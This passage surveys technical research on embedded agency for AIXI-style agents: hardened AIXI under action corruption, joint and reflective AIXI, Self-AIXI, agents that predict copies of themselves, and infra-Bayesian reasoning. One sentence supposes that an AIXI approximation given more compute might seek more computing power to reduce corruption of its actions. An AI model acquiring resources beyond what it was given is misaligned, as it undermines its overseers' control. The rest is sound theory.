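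An ordinary AIXI that remembers the actions its body carried out will correctly learn that cleaning the room always earns 3 points and that ramming the wall always loses 20. It predicts the results of its actions perfectly. Because it plans to clean and never to ram the wall, it expects 3 points per cycle and goes back into the room. Wyeth says the robot would keep returning to the room and planning to "just behave properly" this time.

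AIXI makes this mistake because it treats every action in its history as an intervention, including one it didn't choose. The radiation made the robot ram the wall, so the ramming is evidence about the radiation, but AIXI ignores this evidence. Wyeth compares AIXI to someone who watches a friend play a video game badly and then takes over the controller. The new player learns nothing about the rules of the game from the friend's poor choices.

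Xia's proposal to attach sensors to AIXI's hardware doesn't solve this. A scanner could report the state of each transistor, and AIXI would learn to predict the readings. But Rob points out that AIXI would still expect its next action to follow from its memories in the usual way, whatever the scanner showed.

Hutter and Wyeth disagreed for some time about whether AIXI could discover that its thinking is physical, as people did when electrodes in the brain changed their behaviour. They eventually realized that they had different definitions in mind. AIXI's original definition picks the policy with the highest expected reward from the start. It doesn't determine what AIXI does after an action that it would never have chosen. One can let AIXI accept that action as part of its history and do its best from there, which gives the robot that keeps going back into the room. Hutter and Wyeth's alternative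 is for AIXI to work out what it would have chosen:

a*ₜ = π(a*₁e₁ … a*ₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁)

Here π is AIXI's policy, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. The agent recalculates its choice for each past cycle from the percepts it remembers, and uses these choices in place of the actions its body carried out. Wyeth calls this agent "hardened AIXI", after the practice of hardening electronics against radiation.

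| | Ordinary AIXI | Hardened AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| History after a flipped bit | "I rammed the wall and lost 20 points" | "I chose to clean and lost 20 points" |
| Expected reward for choosing to clean the room | 3 | −1.6, after enough experience |
| Next decision | Go back into the room | Stay in the corridor |

### The theorem

Let f give the probability that action a′ reaches the environment when the agent chooses a. This may depend on earlier actions and percepts, for example on whether the robot is in the reactor room. Action corruption is a change of this kind between the choice and the action. For any environment μ, we can define a second environment μ_f that includes the corruption in its rules:

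μ_f(e||a) = Σ_a′ μ(e||a′) × f(a′ || a, e)

The sum is over every series of actions a′ that might reach μ, and f(a′ || a, e) is the product of the probabilities for each cycle. Wyeth's theorem is that hardened AIXI, with its actions corrupted by f, has the same value in μ as ordinary AIXI has in μ_f with its actions uncorrupted.

The proof starts from the probability that the corrupted agent produces actions a′ and percepts e, which is μ(e||a′) multiplied by the probability of each action in a′. Hardened AIXI ignores the actions that reached the environment, so the percepts alone determine its choices, a*. We therefore don't need to sum over other choices it might have made, and the probability becomes μ(e||a′) × f(a′ || a*, e). Summing over every a′ gives μ_f(e||a*), the probability that ordinary AIXI would receive the percepts e in μ_f. The reward is part of the percept, so the two agents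 also have the same expected reward.

If μ and f are both computable, so is μ_f, and AIXI already has it among its hypotheses. The usual bound on prediction error then applies, with K(μ_f) in place of K(μ). If the corruption follows the same physics as the rest of the world, μ_f may need only a slightly longer program than μ. So experience can teach AIXI about this kind of damage, contrary to the fourth step of the anvil argument. But AIXI learns about the damage as a fact about the world, such as "choices made in that room often go wrong", and never considers that its choices depend on a computer.

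The theorem guarantees only that hardened AIXI will do as well as AIXI would in μ_f, where AIXI might still do badly because it has a bad prior or explores too little.

### From brain surgery to anvils

The robot can learn about the reactor room by visiting it many times, but an agent can't learn from an anvil strike that destroys it. Wyeth's solution is careful early training. Before engineers give AIXI powerful motors, they let it learn about the outside world and tamper with its computer in ways that do no lasting harm. AIXI has to be able to see what its body does, as if in a mirror, to compare its movements with the actions it chose. It should then learn that physical interference with a certain box makes its actions go wrong, and that stronger interference does so for longer. From there it is a small step to expect that an anvil falling on the box would make them go wrong permanently,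 perhaps with no reward ever again.

Xia has a similar idea in the dialogue. The trainers could hold a magnet to one of AIXI's fuses and let it see its arm slow down. Rob objects that AIXI will learn little from the experience if the tampering makes it forget the tampering. This is also a problem for hardened AIXI, which recalculates its past choices from the percepts it remembers. The theorem assumes those memories are accurate, so it doesn't apply if radiation can change the memories too.

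The theorem doesn't cover the step from magnets to anvils either. That step assumes that a simple hypothesis linking the two will have enough weight, which is plausible for an agent that prefers simple explanations, but nobody has proved it. It also assumes that the engineers include the right experiments and avoid doing real damage. Rob's complaint that AIXI would depend on its programmers to foresee the dangers therefore still has some merit, although AIXI now has to generalize from physical damage rather than from its trainers' disapproval.

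A further difficulty is that real machines can only approximate AIXI. If engineers gave an approximation more computing power, it might recalculate its old choices, get better answers and conclude that something had corrupted its earlier actions. It might then seek more computing power in order to reduce the corruption. Wyeth suspects that this could happen under some methods of approximation but has not been able to prove it. (His more recent proposal is an agent that predicts its own actions and so needs no hardening.)

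### The Heating Up game

*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) presents a case in which the agent's physical nature matters even though nothing damages the agent. A box contains ten prizes and is meant to give one to each agent. The agent can take a single prize, or it can run a very long computation to crack the box open and take all ten. The box has a thermometer and destroys all its prizes if the agent gets too hot. The agent scores 1 for taking one prize without overheating, 10 for taking all ten without overheating, and 0 if it overheats, whatever else it does.

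Soares argues that Hutter's framework can't describe this game. An environment in that framework responds only to actions, whereas the box responds to how hard the agent has been thinking. Two agents could take the same action and get different rewards because one of them thought for longer.

When Soares announced the report on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked why the computer couldn't have sensors for its own heat and learn which actions went with which temperatures. Soares replied that the framework still has no channel that carries heat from the agent to the environment. An agent with a high score in Hutter's framework might do well if someone added such a channel, but its score doesn't guarantee this.

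Wyeth considers the game a weak example. If an approximation of AIXI controls which computations run on its hardware, then starting a computation is one of its actions, and it will learn that some computations produce heat. If it has no such control, the game is unfair to it, though with some experience it could still predict that it will overheat.

Each side is partly right about AIXItl, the computable version that goes through every short program in every cycle. Suppose this much computation always triggers the thermometer. AIXItl will then get 0 every time, and it will soon correctly expect to, so its failure doesn't come from a false belief. It loses because it has no way to compute less for a few cycles, and a better prior would not help. If its designers gave it an action that slowed down its processor, the game would become an ordinary environment that it could learn, but the agent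 would no longer be AIXItl as Hutter defined it.

In Wyeth's improved version of the game, the heat affects the agent's own hardware, so thinking too hard makes the agent take actions it didn't intend. Ordinary AIXI would never learn to expect this, because it plans its future decisions instead of predicting them. Hardened AIXI could learn it the way the robot learns about the reactor room. But it still could not decide how long to think, and Wyeth no longer believes that the theory of AIXI can directly address that problem, because AIXI has unlimited computation.

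## When the agent is part of what it must learn

The bound on AIXI's prediction errors holds only if the true environment is among those AIXI considers. This assumption, called realizability, fails in two ways when the agent is part of the world.

AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in its class, so a world that contains an AIXI is outside the class. If two AIXIs play a game, each is part of the other's environment, so the bound doesn't apply to either.

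The other failure comes from the agent's size, and it affects every agent that runs on a real computer. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* that such an agent is smaller than the world it lives in. It can't hold even one hypothesis that describes the world in full detail, and using Bayes' rule would require comparing many. All its hypotheses will be simplifications and therefore, strictly speaking, false.

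### Updating without the truth

Suppose Everett ignores what Alice sends and flips a fair coin for each reply. Alice considers only two hypotheses, that he replies 1 with probability 2/3 and that he does so with probability 1/3. Each 1 doubles the odds in favour of the first hypothesis and each 0 halves them, so the odds are 2 to the power of the lead of 1s over 0s. After 10,000 rounds, a lead of 100 in either direction is not unusual, and it makes Alice more than 10³⁰ to one sure of a false hypothesis. The lead will eventually shrink to zero and grow in the other direction, making her just as sure of the other hypothesis, and these reversals will continue forever.

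If Everett's coin lands on 1 in 60% of flips, Alice does become certain of "two thirds", the closer of her two hypotheses. If Everett then sells tickets for 0.65 points that pay 1 point when his next reply is a 1, Alice buys one every round. She expects to gain about 0.017 points per ticket but loses 0.05 on average. Her losses won't change her mind, because her only other hypothesis predicts the replies even worse.

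AIXI is much better off than Alice, since its class contains both of these coins and every other computable one. If the truth is missing from its class, AIXI still has a weaker guarantee that its predictions will never be much worse, in total, than those of its best hypothesis. But the best computable prediction of another AIXI may be poor, and as before, the guarantee covers only the actions AIXI takes.

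Adding the missing agent to the class doesn't solve the problem, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains with two agents who are uncertain about each other. If Alice adds Bob's policy to her hypotheses, her mixture changes, and so does the policy that is best for her. Bob then has to add her new policy, which changes his own, and Alice's hypotheses may not include the policy he ends up with. They need a class that already contains the agents who reason with it. Such a class would let each agent give the other's true policy some prior probability. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that Bayesian players of a repeated game who do this end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone.

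### Predicting one's own actions

The most direct way to include AIXI in its own model of the world is to have it predict the whole history, including its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI. Its hypotheses are programs that output actions and percepts in turn, and it plans using the percepts that a mixture of these programs predicts. Wyeth and Hutter note that researchers usually assumed this approach would fail but did not prove it.

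In joint AIXI, an action changes the weights of the hypotheses before any percept arrives. If ρ is the mixture and λ is one of the hypotheses, then after history h and action a

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) ÷ ρ(a | h)

Ordinary AIXI has no such step. The table shows its effect on an Alice with two joint hypotheses.

| How often Alice sends 1 | Everett's reply | At the start | If Alice sends 1 | If Alice sends 0 |
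|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | Always 1 | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 20% of the time | Always 0 | 50% | 20% | 80% |

Everett ignores Alice under both hypotheses. Yet Alice assigns an 80% probability to a reply of 1 if she sends a 1, and 20% if she sends a 0, so if she wants 1s, she will send a 1. Ordinary AIXI, with the same two hypotheses about Everett, would assign 50% in either case.

This resembles the self-delusion of the agent that used a coin to choose which box to open and so became sure of a prize. Alice makes the same mistake if neither hypothesis describes how she really chooses. If one of them does, because some common cause shapes both her choices and Everett's replies, her action can be evidence about him. This is a problem for Joint AIXI, because no program in its class can compute its choices.

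The effect disappears if the agent's policy and the environment are independent under the prior. Alice would then assign 25% to each of four hypotheses, one for each combination of a habit and a reply. Sending a 1 would change her beliefs about her own habits but not about Everett.

Wyeth and Hutter proved that, for some infinite series of actions, joint AIXI's mixture never fully learns the copy rule, under which Everett returns whatever bit he receives. Again and again, the mixture gives the correct reply a probability below some fixed number less than 1, and the probability it gives to the whole series of correct replies falls to zero. AIXI's own mixture keeps that probability above a fixed positive level because the copy rule is one of its hypotheses. Joint AIXI has no hypothesis for the copy rule alone. It needs a program that also produces the actions, and no program can produce this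 series.

Normalizing the joint mixture helps. Its probabilities for the next bit add up to less than one, since some of its programs may never produce another bit, and normalization divides each probability by their sum. Wyeth and Hutter proved that, with this change, the probability of the correct percept approaches 1 in every deterministic environment in the class that keeps producing percepts, whatever actions the agent takes. The copy rule is such an environment, so the original mixture must have lost probability to programs that stop, not to the wrong bit. If missing probability stands for death, as Martin and colleagues proposed, joint AIXI keeps suspecting that it is about to die, even when the next reply is perfectly predictable.

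It is not known whether a similar result holds for noisy environments, though Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely. They also haven't proved that the learning is fast. Their negative result is limited too, because it assumes that an adversary picks the actions, whereas Joint AIXI would pick its own. Nobody knows whether Joint AIXI would ever pick a sequence of actions that stops it from learning.

They mention a compromise that keeps the joint programs but changes their weights only when percepts arrive. The resulting mixture gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture gives it, so the copy rule can't defeat it. The drawback is that the agent can no longer infer from its own actions which program is running.

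### Reflective oracles

Joint AIXI is not among its own hypotheses because it is harder to compute than they are. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. Giving AIXI's hypotheses an ordinary oracle doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that reasons about programs that use that oracle needs a stronger one, and so on. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described a reflective oracle, which stops this regress by answering questions about programs that may consult the same oracle.

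Each question to the oracle is whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than a given number p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

The random answers prevent a paradox. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program will output a 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if it is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, it would be wrong, because the program would always output a 0 after a yes and a 1 after a no. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs a 1 with probability exactly one half, and the rules allow a random answer in that case. For a similar reason, two players of matching pennies who try to outguess each other end up choosing heads or tails at random with equal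 probability.

We can include an agent in its own hypothesis class by taking as hypotheses all programs that can consult one reflective oracle. A program can find another program's output probabilities to any precision by asking the oracle about it with different values of p, and can therefore work out the mixture of all the hypotheses. It can also use the oracle to choose between two actions. If the actions are equally good, the oracle's answer is random, which doesn't matter. The agent that acts optimally under the mixture is therefore itself a program with access to the oracle. So is any world that combines such agents with computable surroundings, and AIXI's guarantees about prediction apply in that world.

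If a program might run forever without an output, the oracle must assign the missing probability to 0 and 1, and it may divide it in any way that keeps its answers consistent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes this as a departure from Solomonoff's idea, because probability now enters the mixture for reasons unrelated to simplicity. The added probability does not harm predictions in worlds that always produce a next percept.

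A reflective oracle can't physically exist, but Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in 2016 that at least one is limit-computable, meaning that a program's guesses at its answer probabilities can approach the right values. Exact AIXI is not limit-computable. If two actions are equally good, improving estimates of their values may keep changing which one looks best, so the program's guess at AIXI's action never settles. Only a version that accepts actions slightly worse than the best is limit-computable. Reflective AIXI, the agent built with the oracle, can choose at random between tied actions. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that it is easier to approximate than the original and better suited to a world that contains it.

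### Planning one step ahead

Reflective AIXI still plans all its future actions as though it will control them. The robot that kept returning to the reactor room, planning to behave well, made the same mistake. An agent could instead choose only its next action and predict the later ones.

In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, introduced an agent of this kind, Self-AIXI. It has one mixture over environments, ξ, and another over policies, ζ, which it updates by watching its own actions. In each cycle it takes

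aₜ = argmaxₐ Q(h, a)

where Q(h, a) is the reward it expects if it takes action a now and afterwards behaves as ζ predicts. At first, ζ may predict foolish behaviour, and the agent improves on it by one step. Then ζ learns to predict these improved choices, and the agent improves on those. Over time, its short search can achieve what AIXI achieves by searching through every future.

Catt and colleagues were mainly interested in this saving. Successful game-playing programs such as MuZero also train a network to predict the results of their own search. An approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three of five small tests and matched it in the other two.

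Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI combines one-step planning with a single joint mixture over programs that share a reflective oracle. In the robot's place, this agent would learn that it tends to ram the wall when it is in the reactor room, include those collisions in its forecast when deciding whether to go in, and stay out. Unlike hardened AIXI, it doesn't need a recalculated record of what it meant to do. It is weaker when faulty wiring always swaps two actions, because hardened AIXI can learn to choose the wrong one on purpose, whereas self-reflective AIXI chooses the action it wants its body to carry out.

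### Sink or swim

An agent that only predicts its later actions may not trust itself. Wyeth gives the example of an agent that lives on one island but would prefer another. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink.

Suppose the agent earns 0.5 points per cycle on its island and nothing in the cycle when it jumps. After that, it earns 1 point per cycle if it swims and nothing if it sinks. Each cycle's reward counts for 10% less than the one before, and we scale values so that 1 point in every cycle is worth 1. Staying forever is then worth 0.5, and jumping and then swimming is worth 0.9. AIXI jumps because it plans both steps. Self-AIXI multiplies the 0.9 by the probability q that it will swim, so it jumps only if q is above about 56%. If q is 40%, it values jumping at 0.36 and stays.

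Once in the water, the agent would compare swimming with sinking and swim. But it has never been in the water, and while it stays on land it gets no direct evidence about how it would act in water. Its actions on land do give it indirect evidence. If it has taken the best available action a thousand times there, the simple hypothesis "I take the best available action" should have gained a lot of weight, and that hypothesis implies that it would swim. Whether this is enough to convince the agent depends on its prior.

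Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's performance converges to AIXI's if Self-AIXI includes its own policy among its hypotheses and is "sensible off-policy". The second condition limits the gap between what the agent expects to earn and the best it could earn. With a discount factor of 0.9, the gap after its worst alternative action must be less than 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11, times the average gap after its own actions. On the island, the gap is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 after staying and 1 − q after jumping, so the condition requires 1 − q to be below 0.444, which means q above 56%. The agent would jump above that same threshold anyway, so Wyeth's complaint that the condition "essentially assumes the conclusion" is correct in this example.

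Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition holds except for some exotic classes of environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* disproves this. For any fixed number of steps that an agent plans ahead, there is a universal machine and a computable environment for which the agent never comes to act optimally by its own beliefs, even though the truth is in its class. The proof uses a dogmatic prior, this time about the agent's own later behaviour. Planning two steps ahead would solve the island problem as described, but not if the crossing took many strokes and the agent could give up at any of them. An agent that plans further and further ahead as it ages does converge. But the further ahead it plans, the more it assumes that it will control its own actions, which is the assumption that misled the robot.

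Kim and Lee report that their proof method for AIQI shows that Self-AIXI comes within any chosen margin of optimal in the long run, without requiring the off-policy condition. The agent in the counterexample never tries the action it has misjudged. AIQI makes occasional random moves, and an agent that did the same would eventually jump in and discover that it can swim.

Wyeth looked for a more natural condition, which he calls self-trust. His theorem was that self-reflective AIXI acts almost optimally if it is nearly certain that it is in a particular deterministic environment and that it will keep choosing actions as self-reflective AIXI does. He later noted in the proof that the theorem is broken, because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it would not take. He suggests that a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle might allow a repair, but doubts that the theorem is true as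 stated.

The islander can go wrong even when it is 99% sure of a hypothesis that correctly describes both the world and its own way of choosing. Suppose this hypothesis predicts that the islander will stay and gives a jump zero probability. To evaluate a jump, the islander has to condition on jumping, which reduces that hypothesis's weight to zero. All its predictions about the jump then come from the hypotheses that made up the other 1%. If those predict that it would sink, it stays, as the 99% hypothesis predicted.

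The same thing could happen to an agent that reads its own source code. It would become almost certain of its next action and would have to judge the alternatives by whatever unlikely hypotheses were left. Wyeth points out that it would never divide by zero, since the mixture gives every finite history nonzero probability, but he leaves open what it would do.

### Worlds with other agents of the same kind

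*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a 2025 report from a group at Google that included Hutter, develops joint prediction into a theory of agents who predict each other. In this theory, a "universe" is a hypothesis about both the agent and its surroundings. Agents use their own actions, as well as their percepts, as evidence about which universe they are in.

The report offers two ways to ensure that the true universe is in the class. One extends the reflective oracle from separate environments to whole universes. The other uses a new oracle that answers questions only about the agents' shared mixture, such as whether the mixture gives the next bit a probability greater than p. This mixture is called a reflective universal inductor, and the report proves that a consistent one exists. Like Solomonoff's mixture, it leaves out programs that never produce an output. But all the agents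 who use it must have the same prior, and they can ask only a limited number of questions per action, so they can plan only approximately and a limited number of steps ahead.

With either oracle, a universe made of such agents and a suitable environment is in the agents' hypothesis class. Each agent's predictions, including those about the other agents, therefore converge to the truth. The agents don't need to work through "I think that you think that I think", because their hypotheses already describe worlds in which everyone is predicting everyone else.

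These agents behave differently from AIXI when they interact with other agents like themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does, so an agent that treats the other's choice as independent of its own will defect. An agent that knows it is playing an exact copy of itself can reason that both will make the same choice, so it will get 2 points if it cooperates and 1 if it defects.

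In the report's analysis, the agents have to discover that they are copies. Let r be the probability that the other player is a copy, and c the probability that an unrelated player would cooperate. Cooperating earns 2r + 2c(1 − r) points on average, and defecting earns 1 + 2c(1 − r). An agent that cares only about the current round should therefore cooperate when r is above one half. Suppose r starts at 10%, and an unrelated player has an even chance of defecting in each of the early rounds. Each of these rounds in which both players make the same choice doubles the odds that they are copies.

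| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Probability that the other player is a copy | Next choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | Defect |
| 1 | 18% | Defect |
| 2 | 31% | Defect |
| 3 | 47% | Defect |
| 4 | 64% | Cooperate |

Both agents calculate the same numbers, so both switch in the fifth round and cooperate from then on. But if the prior gives at least one ninth of its weight to policies that defect for as long as the other player does, the evidence never gets strong enough to make them switch, and the two copies defect forever.

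An agent that cooperates with its copy is following evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that the agent would be most pleased to learn it had taken. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects, which in this case is defecting, because neither copy's choice affects the other's. The report argues that an agent's choice is part of how the universe unfolds, not an intervention from outside. This view is consistent with the earlier reason for ignoring one's own actions as evidence, because that reason does not apply when an agent faces a copy of itself.

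Simplicity favours universes that contain copies. Suppose a policy takes 1,000 bits to describe. Two unrelated policies of that length take 2,000 bits, but a policy and its copy might take 1,010, the extra ten being an instruction to run the program twice. The report measures the similarity between a policy π and an environment ν as

log₂ [ w(π, ν) ÷ (w(π) × w(ν)) ]

which is about 990 bits in this case. It proves that under any Solomonoff prior some pairs have a similarity as large as one likes, so such a prior never treats agent and environment as independent. The limit on the agent's total prediction error falls by the same number of bits, although the report cautions that the actual error may fall by less or not at all.

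Wyeth thinks this matters less. He argues that with a reflective oracle, a joint mixture and a pair of separate mixtures always stay within a constant factor of each other, so enough evidence can override the difference between them. That is reassuring about the agent's predictions of what it later observes, but it doesn't settle what the agent should do in a single game against a copy of itself, or what it should expect from an action it never takes, because it doesn't get enough evidence in those cases.

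The report's theorem about behaviour has the same limit. Its agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each acts optimally by its own beliefs and nothing it sees contradicts them. But when the agents don't know the rewards in advance, any set of deterministic policies can be such an equilibrium if the beliefs are pessimistic enough. Treating actions as evidence may make this problem worse. A dogmatic AIXI believes that leaving its routine will cause a disaster, while an embedded agent can also treat having left its routine as evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

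### Hypotheses that leave things out

Reflective oracles solve the problem of a world that contains an equally powerful agent, but not the problem of a world too big to model. In infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, a hypothesis doesn't have to give a single probability to every possible percept. It can be a set of probability distributions that agree about some things and vary freely on the rest.

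Suppose Alice watches a long series of bits. Every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, and the odd-numbered bits come from something too complicated for her to model. Her hypothesis can be the set of all distributions in which each even bit repeats the bit before it. This set contains the true distribution even if no program could produce the odd bits, and Alice doesn't have to know which member it is.

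She then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over all members of the set. If she can bet a point at even odds on each bit or pass, she passes on the odd bits and bets that each even bit will repeat the last one. This guarantees her one point for every two bits. Modeling the odd bits as fair coin flips would be different, because it makes a definite claim about them. Someone who believed that claim would accept a bet on 1 that wins 1.1 points or loses 1, and could lose every time. Alice declines that bet because some member of her set makes every odd bit a 0.

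An infra-Bayesian agent can still learn. It gives prior weights to many such sets, for example one in which even bits repeat and one in which they invert, and a set loses its influence when the evidence contradicts all its members. The worst member of a set may change after an observation, so an agent that simply restarted its worst-case calculation might abandon a plan that was good when the agent made it. Kosoy and Appel avoid this by keeping two numbers with each distribution, one for how probable it made the observations so far and one for the reward the plan would have earned in the cases that did not occur.

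The true environment still has to be in one of the agent's sets, but this is a much weaker requirement than having that exact environment as a hypothesis. The drawback is that the agent has to assume the worst about everything its hypotheses leave unspecified. If the odd bits could also destroy Alice, and her hypothesis didn't specify when, every policy might have the same terrible worst case, and comparing worst cases wouldn't help her choose. Her sets therefore also have to be narrow enough that some policies have better worst cases than others.

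### Limited computation

The repairs differ in what they need to be true and in what they leave unsolved.

| Agent | What its main guarantee assumes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Joint AIXI, normalized | A deterministic environment | Noisy environments, and how fast it learns |
| Reflective AIXI | A world of programs that share one oracle | Corruption of its later actions |
| Self-AIXI | Its own policy is in its class, and it is sensible off-policy | When it can trust itself in new situations |
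| Self-reflective AIXI | A world of programs that share one oracle | Whether it matches AIXI where AIXI's assumptions hold |
| The agents of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* | The same, or a shared inductor | Whether they settle on good behaviour |
| Infra-Bayesian agent | The truth is in one of its sets | How to choose the sets, and how to compute the worst case |

All but the last have unlimited computation. Wyeth and Hutter call this the serious limitation of reflective AIXI, and say it leaves unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself. Such an agent also has no use for a calculator or a notepad. Wyeth worries that work on such agents could become a "theory of nothing", since any agent inside a universe with limited computation must be limited too. One could study real agents as their computing power grows, but the result might depend on whether the agent or the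 rest of the world grows faster. Wyeth considers reflective oracles a reasonable model of agents who reason about others no more intelligent than themselves.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that, in practice, a neural network trained on records of agents that predict each other returns its next prediction without simulating any of them. It is still an open problem whether training can make a network behave like a Bayesian with a preference for simplicity in a world that keeps changing.

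A theory of limited agents has to deal with uncertainty about calculations the agent hasn't finished. If Alice knows Everett's program but can't run it in time, she doesn't know his reply, even though no fact about the world is hidden from her. One approach assigns probabilities to the results of unfinished calculations. Wyeth notes that the best proposals of this kind should beat every polynomial-time method, but take exponential time themselves. Infra-Bayesianism can instead leave the result unmodelled, as Alice did with the odd bits. Wyeth finds infra-Bayesianism more promising the more he studies it, but he suspects that looking for algorithms with provable guarantees won't show how a superintelligent system would behave, since such a system might have found better ones.
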